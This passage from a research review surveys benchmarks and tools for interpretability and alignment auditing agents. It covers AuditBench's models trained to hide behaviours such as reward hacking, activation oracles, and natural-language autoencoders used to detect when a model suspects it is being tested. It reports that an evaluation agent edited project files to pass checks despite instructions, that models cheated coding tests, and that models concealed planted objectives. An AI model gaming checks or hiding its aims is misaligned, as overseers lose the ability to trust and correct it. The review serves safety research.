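If three hypotheses fail, the agent keeps the last one as a tentative explanation and moves on. A finished account can therefore mix roles that passed a test with roles that are guesses.

The agent that Haklay and colleagues built also uses activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, along with attention patterns and the logit lens, a method that translates a component's output into the words it makes more likely. The agent writes its own test sentences as well. One head it studied helps to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To find out whether this head responds to grammatical roles in general or only to people giving things, the agent tried a sentence about a company sending a proposal to a client.

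### Functions and networks built from known programs

The first tests of automated explainers with known answers were small. OpenAI's 2023 project, for example, used 19 artificial neurons. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 functions for an agent to investigate. Some do arithmetic or rearrange letters. Others imitate a neuron that responds to a concept such as road transport, or look up facts such as a country's capital. Many have a planted irregularity. One returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America, in which case it returns "undefined". The agent can't see inside the functions, so it has to choose inputs and study the outputs.

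GPT-4 was the best explainer tested, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its score depended heavily on the scoring method. It wrote code that exactly reproduced a string function 23% of the time. When a judge model used GPT-4's descriptions of string functions to pick the right example out of three, it was correct 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The second test is more forgiving because a vague description can be enough to rule out two unrelated examples.

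In MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, Rott Shaham attributes many of the failures to insufficient sampling, saying that agents often overlook details where a function is noisy or irregular. Agents also tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a neuron that responds to spiders. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a few relevant words to start from, its score on the imitation neurons rose from 56% to 89%.

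But GPT-4 sometimes had the right data and misread it. One numeric function falls from 9.7 to 0.7 around *x* = 5.7. The agent tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but reported that the fall happens between −6 and 0. For the road transport neuron, it recorded 0.98 for "car" and "bus" but 0.13 for "train", and concluded that the neuron responds to ground transportation. This label is too broad, like "references to Texas", but here the agent had already seen the counterexample, "train".

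These results are three years old, and FIND's functions have no internal structure for an agent to explain. To test explanations of circuits, researchers need a network whose parts have known roles. A tool called Tracr produces such networks by translating a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The letter-counting program, for example, computes

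fraction at position *i* = (1/*i*) × (number of "x" among the first *i* letters)

Tracr turns this into an MLP that marks each "x" with a 1 and an attention head that averages the marks. Anyone with the program knows what both parts do.

The weights Tracr produces don't look like those of a trained network, so an agent might do well on them for reasons that don't apply to trained networks. InterpBench, a later collection, addresses this by training a more natural network to follow the same program. During training, the researchers copy activations from one run into another and require the output to change as it would if they had copied the corresponding variable in the program. They also penalise any contribution from components outside the intended circuit. The finished network has realistic weights, but its parts still have the planned roles.

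Khan and colleagues took 84 of these networks, with 163 components between them, and wrote a description of each component from the original program. They also put each component into one of five categories, such as "indicator" for a part that detects something and "aggregator" for a part that combines information across positions. Four language models then took turns running the agent:

| Model running the agent | Category correct | Description score (0 to 1) | Network's task identified | Code that ran without error |
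|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components belong to one category and an agent that always chose it would score 44%. The description scores show that agents often recognised the type of component without correctly identifying its specific function. Two judge models marked the descriptions, and the researchers kept the lower mark. On a sample of 17 components, these marks agreed substantially with those of human raters.

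In the same sample, the hypotheses of the three strongest models almost always followed from what they had observed. The agents' tests were more often at fault. In one network that flags spam keywords, an agent claimed that an MLP combined information from earlier words, then planned to disable a neuron and watch for worse performance. That test could not show whether the information came from earlier words. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code crashed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code but designed weaker tests.

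A correct answer also doesn't show that an agent tested anything. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues compared their agent with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running on the same Claude model but free to choose its own method. Both identified the network's task 76.7% of the time, but Claude Code ran an intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

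### Models trained to hide a behaviour

Audits are broader than circuit analysis because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and other people or agents try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to reward hack, or aim for high training scores in ways its developers did not intend, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four human teams found it. In another game that year, auditors who could only send prompts and read answers failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

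People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) introduced three agents that could do audit work repeatedly. The first investigated the model from Marks and colleagues' game. The second builds tests for particular behaviours, and Anthropic reported that 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. The third holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten cases, the 95% Wilson interval for that success rate is about 40% to 89%, and this assumes the ten were a random sample of the behaviours auditors care about.

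AuditBench is much larger, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Some models learned from conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others from 40,000 made-up documents reporting that the model behaved this way. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. One method showed the model only answers with the confession removed, and a tougher method also penalised the original confessions. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of the methods used to teach it and to hide it.

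The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens and then gave ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A judge model counted the audit as a success if any of the ten was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, another language model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text instead of as a chat assistant.

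Tools that look inside the model helped less. For models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the training was tougher, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. The tools did make a difference in some cases, such as a model that was selectively sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this in one of 16 runs using chat. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to AI governance gave it ideas for what to ask, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a kind of activation reader. But it succeeded in 15 with a tool that didn't use activations and helped another model write openings for the target's answers.

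Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes did not use the good evidence their tools produced. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. Misleading evidence also caused problems. When the researchers altered activations to make a model more honest, it often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

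In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues report better results for internal evidence on narrower questions. Their system reads graphs of how features influence each other, like the one for the Dallas question. On three tasks, it matched or beat methods that did not use the graphs. One task was to extract a secret that researchers had trained a model to keep. An agent that knows there is a secret to extract has an easier job than an auditor, who has to work out what kind of problem to look for.

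AuditBench's success rates say little about audits that find nothing. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the rates don't show how often an agent would accuse an innocent one. Missed behaviours also limit what a clean report is worth. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden behaviour and that an auditor never makes a false accusation. If it finds 58% of hidden behaviours, the chance that a model it clears has one is

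0.10 × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

The hardest models in AuditBench were those trained on conversations and given the tougher training against confessing. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded on them only 22.2% of the time. At that success rate, a clean report would lower the estimated chance that a model has a hidden behavior only from 10% to about 8%.

### Rediscovering published circuits

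The models in these tests are artificial, so researchers also ask whether agents can reproduce what people found in ordinary models. Haklay and colleagues collected six circuits from earlier papers:

| Task | Model | Components | Groups in the published account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing "John gave a drink to" | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| The same task | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
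| Completing acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Naming an object's colour | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | Llama 7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The first task is indirect object identification (IOI), whose circuit is probably the best known in the field. Claude Opus 4.1 investigated each component separately, then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 matched Claude's explanations to the published ones. The agent made 6,382 tool calls across all runs and typically ran four or five rounds of experiments per component.

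The agent often but not consistently agreed with the published accounts. A much simpler *one-shot* system did about as well. In that system, the researchers ran a fixed set of experiments and gave Claude all the results at once, so it could not test its own ideas. Letting the agent choose its experiments brought no consistent gain on these six circuits.

Haklay and colleagues argue that the comparison doesn't measure what the agent does better, since only the agent can notice a gap in its evidence and design an experiment to fill it. This is a fair criticism of the scoring, which doesn't account for how a system reached its answer. Their argument would be more convincing if the agent's extra experiments had led to better explanations on some independent measure.

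The published accounts were not a reliable answer key either. One of these circuits included the "previous-token head" that put most attention on the previous token in only 42% of passages. In the circuit for objects and boxes, both systems also found heads that did not consistently behave as the original paper described.

Memory was another problem. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by layer and number and gave their published roles. GPT-5 also recalled parts of the account, so both explainer and judge had seen the answer. This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the investigation, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terminology. Its answers also contained mistakes that one wouldn't expect from simple copying. For the boxes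 circuit, Claude didn't claim to know the paper, but it guessed a mechanism similar to the published one without running an experiment.

To find out whether Claude was using the evidence at all, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled versions of the same results:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

When α is 0, Claude sees the real results, and when α is 1, it sees only shuffled ones. Its accuracy on the IOI circuit changed little until α passed 0.7 and then dropped substantially. Claude must have been using the experiments, because an agent that answered purely from memory would have done equally well at every α.

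The flat stretch below 0.7 is harder to interpret. Claude might have relied on its memory of the paper when the evidence was damaged, or it might have found the real pattern despite the noise. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the same name in ten prompts. At α = 0.6, that name still keeps about 32%. A shuffled peak of 48% appears elsewhere, but if the shuffling differs from prompt to prompt, only the true peak stays in the same place. A careful reader could recover the pattern without having read the paper.

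### Swapping weights between heads

Because the published accounts were unreliable as an answer key, Haklay and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't need one. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model's output. An attention head has two sets of weights that can be exchanged separately. The KQ weights determine which tokens it attends to, and the OV weights determine what information it passes on. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is

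dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Here it compares the model's next-token predictions before and after the exchange, and it is 0 if the predictions are identical. The researchers calculated it for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 examples of the task.

They then asked whether heads that an explainer had grouped together were closer to each other than to heads in other groups. The usual score for this is the silhouette. If *a* is a head's average distance to the rest of its own group, and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette is

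*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A group of interchangeable heads that differ from all the others scores close to 1. Random groups score below 0, since *b* is the smallest of several averages and will often be smaller than *a*. These are the averages for five of the tasks:

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
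| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

On this measure, both systems found some real structure, but usually less than people had. The gap was largest for the 64-head circuit, where the published groups scored 0.17 and the agent's scored −0.13. Results varied a lot between runs. The agent's best grouping of the acronym heads scored 0.30, well above the published grouping, so a researcher could run an agent many times and keep the highest-scoring grouping.

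The published groups don't score very highly. A silhouette of 0.21 means a typical head is only about a fifth closer to its own group than to the next one. For object colours, the published groups scored no better than the machine-made ones. On four of the five tasks, Haklay and colleagues found that groupings with higher silhouettes tended to agree more with the published ones. This supports the measure only to the extent that the published groups are right, which was the assumption the researchers wanted to avoid.

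Silhouettes also don't measure whether a group's description is true. If an explainer sorted the heads perfectly but attached each description to the wrong group, its score would not change. Two heads could also be interchangeable because neither has much effect on the output. The measure can show that a grouping is poor, but someone still has to test the explainer's descriptions.

### Grading how the agent reached its answer

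MechEvalAgent, a tool from Chenhao Tan's team, examines the research behind an answer. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) used it on 30 interpretability projects. In ten, an agent had tried to replicate a published result, and in another ten, an agent had worked on an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. People had done the other ten. For each project, the tool reran the experiments and filled in a checklist on coherence, reproducibility and generalisation.

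More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Some failures were minor, such as missing software packages, but others undermined the conclusion. An agent replicating the IOI study wrote that its results strongly supported its account of the circuit, although that circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance on the task. Another agent evaluated a circuit on only the first 20 examples without disclosing this. In a third project, disabling the supposedly important circuit did less damage than disabling random components. A judge that compared only final answers would have passed the IOI report if its description of the circuit matched the published one.

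Three of the researchers went through the same checklists by hand, taking an average of 2.2 hours per project. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on more than 80% of the checks. It caught 67 of the 87 problems they had found and reported another 51 that they had not. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when it could read the code but not run it, or could read only the report, so its high agreement with them depended mostly on running the experiments.

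The 51 extra problems may overstate MechEvalAgent's advantage over human reviewers. Bai and colleagues ran it three times on each project and counted a check as failed if any run marked it as failed, while only one person reviewed each project. Three people pooling their objections would also have found more problems than one person did. The researchers rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they had designed the tool.

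MechEvalAgent also had some of the faults it is meant to detect. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to make the project pass, despite instructions not to, until the researchers restricted its access. Bai, Holtzman and Tan wrote in their 2025 blog post *MechEvalAgent* that the tool's questions for testing generalisation often miss the point. The tool's most dependable findings are the ones a person can confirm by running a few lines of code, such as the negative score for the IOI circuit.

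### From testbeds to frontier models

Developers want to use these agents on frontier models, where nobody knows the answers. Results from planted behaviours may not carry over to those models. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that emerged in ordinary training might be spread more widely. Their results also suggest that agents benefit from traces left by the planting. Having the target model continue plain text worked best on models trained on documents, which are also plain text. Another model had been trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent made it write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training data.

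The best response is to plant behaviours in many different ways and see how much the results change. AuditBench does this, and average success across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest kind of model to 22.2% on the hardest, although the behaviours were the same. An agent that did well on every kind of model would deserve more confidence than one that had succeeded on a single kind, but nobody knows whether a natural behaviour would fall within this range of difficulty, or where. There is also some evidence from behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that its red-teaming agent brought up tendencies that the company had described in Claude 4, including the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. This shows that agents can notice an unplanted behaviour, but not that they would find one the model was concealing.

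Another reason for doubt is that test answers leak into training data. Any published testbed can become training material for the next explainer, and AuditBench's models and training data are public. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping test networks private or by generating new cases, since programs can produce functions like those in FIND almost without limit. Khan and colleagues left the IOI networks out of their benchmark, and for a test on an ordinary model they chose a circuit whose description appeared after the explainers' reported training cut-offs. New cases protect against recall of particular answers, but they do less against informed guessing if they all resemble the old ones, as Claude's guess about the boxes circuit suggests.

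An agent might do well on a testbed and badly elsewhere, even if it had never seen the testbed before. Khan and colleagues tested agents on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary open language model. Three people graded the agents' descriptions of the components. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the 84 built networks, got one right and seven wrong. It repeatedly mistook signals that accompanied the right answer for signals that produced it. This is only one small circuit, but anyone who chose an agent for it by testbed score would have picked the worst of the three.

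The same result is encouraging about the other two models, whose experimental habits did carry over to a network that wasn't built to be explained. It also suggests a way to address the worry about unknown answers. Researchers can use testbeds to test whether an agent designs sound experiments and reports them honestly, then check for the same conduct when it studies a frontier model. They have no answer key there, but they can still inspect the agent's plans, code and results. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments in the record for people to review.

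This reply works best for the kinds of mechanisms that researchers already understand. Researchers can plant only what they can write as a program or demonstrate in training data, so no testbed contains a mechanism that people have no description for. An agent could run a sound experiment on such a mechanism, find that the result fitted the closest familiar idea, and stop there. An agent made a simple version of this mistake with Schwettmann and colleagues' road transport neuron. It chose good test words and recorded the responses accurately, but it settled for "ground transportation". The researchers knew that was too broad only because they had written the neuron themselves.

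## Can a model trained to read activations be believed?

An interpretability agent records its plans, code and results, which lets other people rerun its work. But an activation reader turns activations straight into text, and nobody can follow the steps in between. So whether to believe the text depends on how developers trained the reader and how well it does in tests.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with some extra training, and a researcher uses it in four steps:

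1. The target model processes a prompt, and the researcher records its activations at one layer.
2. The researcher writes a second prompt, for the oracle. It gives the layer number, contains one placeholder for each recorded activation, and asks a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. While the oracle processes the placeholders, a program adds each recorded activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at that point: *h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖. The rescaling gives *v* the same strength as *h*.
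4. The oracle answers the question in ordinary language.

The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers, drawn from three sources. Some were questions about the instructions an assistant had been given in a conversation, such as to act like a pirate. Others were existing classification tasks turned into yes-or-no questions. In the rest, the oracle received activations from a stretch of text and had to write up to 20 tokens that came before or after that text.

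An auditor wants to know things like whether a model is concealing something. Nobody has a large collection of activations correctly labelled for that, so the oracle has to generalise from examples about pirates and film reviews. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models that had been given a secret through fine-tuning. In one set, each model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. On two of three kinds of secret, it also matched or beat the best methods that use only prompts and answers.

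The secret word appeared nowhere in the prompts, so the oracle must have got it from the activations. But the oracle is right 21% of the time, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so there is little reason to believe any single answer. Karvonen and colleagues say that it often answers even when its confidence is low, because they did not train it to express uncertainty.

The question can also influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewording moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

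### Natural-language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main method, published in May 2026, does not need questions with known answers. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target. The verbaliser *V* receives an activation *h* and writes a text *z* about it. The reconstructor *R* receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error:

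*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖², where *z* = *V*(*h*)

A sparse autoencoder has to squeeze each activation through a short list of features, and an NLA has to squeeze it through a few paragraphs of prose. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

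At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. To give both models a warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the descriptions. This typically brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new texts. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

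A high FVE does not make the text true. Suppose, hypothetically, that an activation has only two numbers, one for "question about a state capital" and one for "Texas", that the average activation is (0, 0), and that the Dallas question produces (0.6, 0.8). Here are two possible texts:

| Text | Reconstruction | Squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A question about a state capital" | (0.6, 0) | 0.64 | 0.36 |
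| "Someone who lives in Fort Worth asks about a state capital" | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The first text is true. The second contains an invented detail but scores much better, because "Fort Worth" leads the reconstructor to Texas. "A question about a state capital, involving Texas" would score equally well, so training neither favours nor penalises the invention.

The two models could also develop a private code, since the formula doesn't require words to keep their ordinary meaning. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Because the verbaliser is a full language model, it could also draw conclusions that the target never drew and present them as part of the activation. A linear probe or a sparse autoencoder does much simpler arithmetic, so it is less able to add content of its own.

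### False claims and hidden codes

Some of an NLA's claims are about the text the target was reading, so people can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out and judge its claims. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed roughly flat through training even as reconstruction improved. As the Fort Worth example suggests, an NLA can get better at its training task without becoming more truthful.

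The NLA's claims about themes were more reliable than its claims about details. For example, its explanation for a passage about Korean historical records had the right subject but included a chronicle that was not in the passage. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text.

True claims were also more likely than false ones to recur across readings of neighbouring tokens. If readings of several tokens in the Dallas question mentioned Texas and only one mentioned Fort Worth, the claim about Texas would be more credible. But the same verbaliser generates all these readings from closely related activations, so its habitual mistakes could also recur.

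The reconstructor can also be used to check a claim, since deleting a claim from the text should make the reconstruction worse if the claim describes something in the activation. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were noisy in individual texts, so this is at most a weak test of a single claim.

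Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by rewriting the texts without changing their meaning. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow during training. This is good evidence that the reconstructor mostly uses the ordinary meaning of the words. Two other rewrites, which removed contradictory claims or cut the text to two or three sentences, reduced the FVE substantially. The researchers attribute this to lost information. They are probably right, but this also suggests that the contradictory claims gave the reconstructor useful information. They think NLAs would probably develop a private code with enough training.

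None of these error rates covers claims about the target's own processing, such as "the model sees this as a trick to mislead the grader". Nobody can check such a claim against the input. The researchers backed up several such claims with other methods, but only in selected cases.

### Does the model suspect a test?

NLAs could be especially useful for detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Because nobody can observe what the model suspects, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the readings changed to match. They counted the model as aware of the test in a transcript if the grader flagged any of the transcript's 50 readings, taken at random tokens.

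First, researchers compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. On ten of the evaluations, the readings showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

Second, they altered the activations directly. They subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt saying that the model was being tested, which gave them a direction for "being tested". On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added this direction and fell when they subtracted it.

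Third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

These results fit the idea that the readings track suspicion, but some of them would also appear if the verbaliser were only describing the kind of text. A question with four lettered answers looks like an exam whether or not the model suspects anything, and the realistic version has no letters. The grader counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness, although this could simply describe the question's style (GPQA is a well-known benchmark). Altering the activations avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same. However, it shows only that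 the NLA can report a "being tested" direction when researchers put one there, not that the direction affects how the model behaves in a normal run.

The readings also missed some suspicion that the model expressed openly. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Suspicion of a test appeared less often in the readings than in the model's own writing. One reason is that the readings covered only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long. But the readings didn't mention a test even at tokens right next to the written suspicion, which sampling doesn't explain. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model suspects nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons, because a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being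 in a test.

It would be easier to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. They prefer an NLA because the model might lie, and because when asked, it can reconsider the whole conversation and notice clues that it had not put together at the time.

### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford study that lists 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias is a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, not just list its odd habits.

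The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With an NLA, it could find the root cause without access to the model's training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, used the NLA to read the activations, and found a mention of known reward-model biases. The made-up documents were not in the NLA's training text, but the NLA had started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained traces of them. Sparse autoencoders did not help reliably. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

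However, NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that the agent found. When the agent could search only the part of the training data that included the made-up documents, ordinary search worked well and the NLA added nothing. NLAs trained on a later layer produced no mention of reward models, and an auditor who did not already know the answer might not know which layer to read.

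The grading rules may have favoured NLAs somewhat. The researchers took the rules from an earlier study and added a clause giving credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the original rules undervalued it. The change is reasonable, but it rewards the kind of evidence that NLAs produce.

### Calibration of oracles

An oracle that is often wrong could still be useful if its confidence showed which answers to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested this in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, using four oracles and 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

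They compared several ways to get a score. The simplest was to ask the oracle how confident it was from 0 to 100. Another was to ask the original question 20 times and use the share of answers that agreed. A third was *forced choice*, in which a program calculates how probable the oracle finds each of the 20 candidate words and picks the highest. The "separation" columns give the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

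| Target model | Correct, free answer | Correct, forced choice | Separation, stated confidence | Separation, agreement | Separation, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence did not help identify correct answers. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong. Agreement between repeated answers was much more informative. Forced choice best separated right answers from wrong ones, and it also raised accuracy, because free answers were often generic words such as "secret" or "password". The oracles could evidently get more from the activations than their free answers showed.

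Forced choice needs a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective doesn't have. Torrielli and colleagues consider this the hardest and most important case. They suggest that auditors use agreement or the probability of the answer to decide which findings to check first.

### Vague answers and guesses from the text

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce two common faults in oracles, inventing details and giving answers too vague to be wrong. They replaced the questions about instructions with questions about the target's reasoning. To write these, they split a chain of reasoning in two and asked about the second part, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. They also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring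 layers and made the added signal stronger.

To measure the effect of their changes, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of tests for oracles. In one test, the oracle receives activations for identical tokens taken from different contexts. Its answers should differ if it uses more than the tokens. The full set of changes raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. A combined score for avoiding invented content rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. They still describe the gains in capability as marginal and say the oracles frequently invent things.

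Filtering by agreement helped here too. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed were right 94.3% of the time, but an auditor who accepted only those would have an answer in just 19.4% of cases.

A correct answer may also add nothing to what the auditor could have read in the transcript. An oracle can work out roughly what the surrounding text said and answer from that, as any language model with the text could. Bauer and colleagues call this *text inversion* and consider it a major problem for evaluating oracles. But on one task, an oracle given the activations from 50 tokens was better at predicting why a model was about to change its line of reasoning than the target model was with the full text. They say that in many other settings, one could reach the same insight by reading the chain of reasoning.

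### Blind spots from training

One might expect an oracle to read a particular model better if developers trained it on that model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found the opposite in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They gave copies of Qwen3-8B secret words such as "leaf" and "moon", then trained oracles on the activations of different copies. For copies that gave hints and had no other fine-tuning, the results were:

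| Oracle trained on | Named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model, without a secret | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret | 35% |

A simple classifier could still identify the word from the oracle's own activations far more often than chance. Removing the oracle's extra training from some of its middle layers raised the probability of the right word. The failure was also specific to the word the oracle had trained with. When one model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on "leaf" mostly missed "leaf" but could still find "moon", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

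The oracle probably learned to leave the secret out because it was present throughout the oracle's training but never part of a correct answer. Similarly, if a finished model had a hidden objective throughout the oracle's training, the oracle might never mention it, and an auditor could mistake this for evidence that the model had none. Developers could train the oracle on an earlier version of the model, as Karvonen and colleagues did, but that avoids the problem only if the earlier version lacks the objective.

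The evidence is still limited, because Bersia and Gaintseva studied only one small model and five words. The effect was also weaker in copies that refused to discuss the secret. The NLA in the reward-model audit found the planted objective even though it had started as a copy of the audited model, so activation readers don't always develop such blind spots. But testing a reader on other models' secrets would not reveal a blind spot if it had one.

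### Predicting the effect of changing a prompt

Most of these tests use planted secrets. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested activation readers on behaviour that nobody had planted. The standard was whether a reading helps someone predict what the target will do when its prompt changes. Several of the researchers had helped develop activation oracles or NLAs.

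To get suitable cases, they built a system called CHIVE, which works in four steps:

1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigator agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new answers, and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
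4. A separate judge model rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the output range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The parameter names apparently caused the mistake, which appeared in only 1 of 30 answers after the agent renamed them *a* and *b*.

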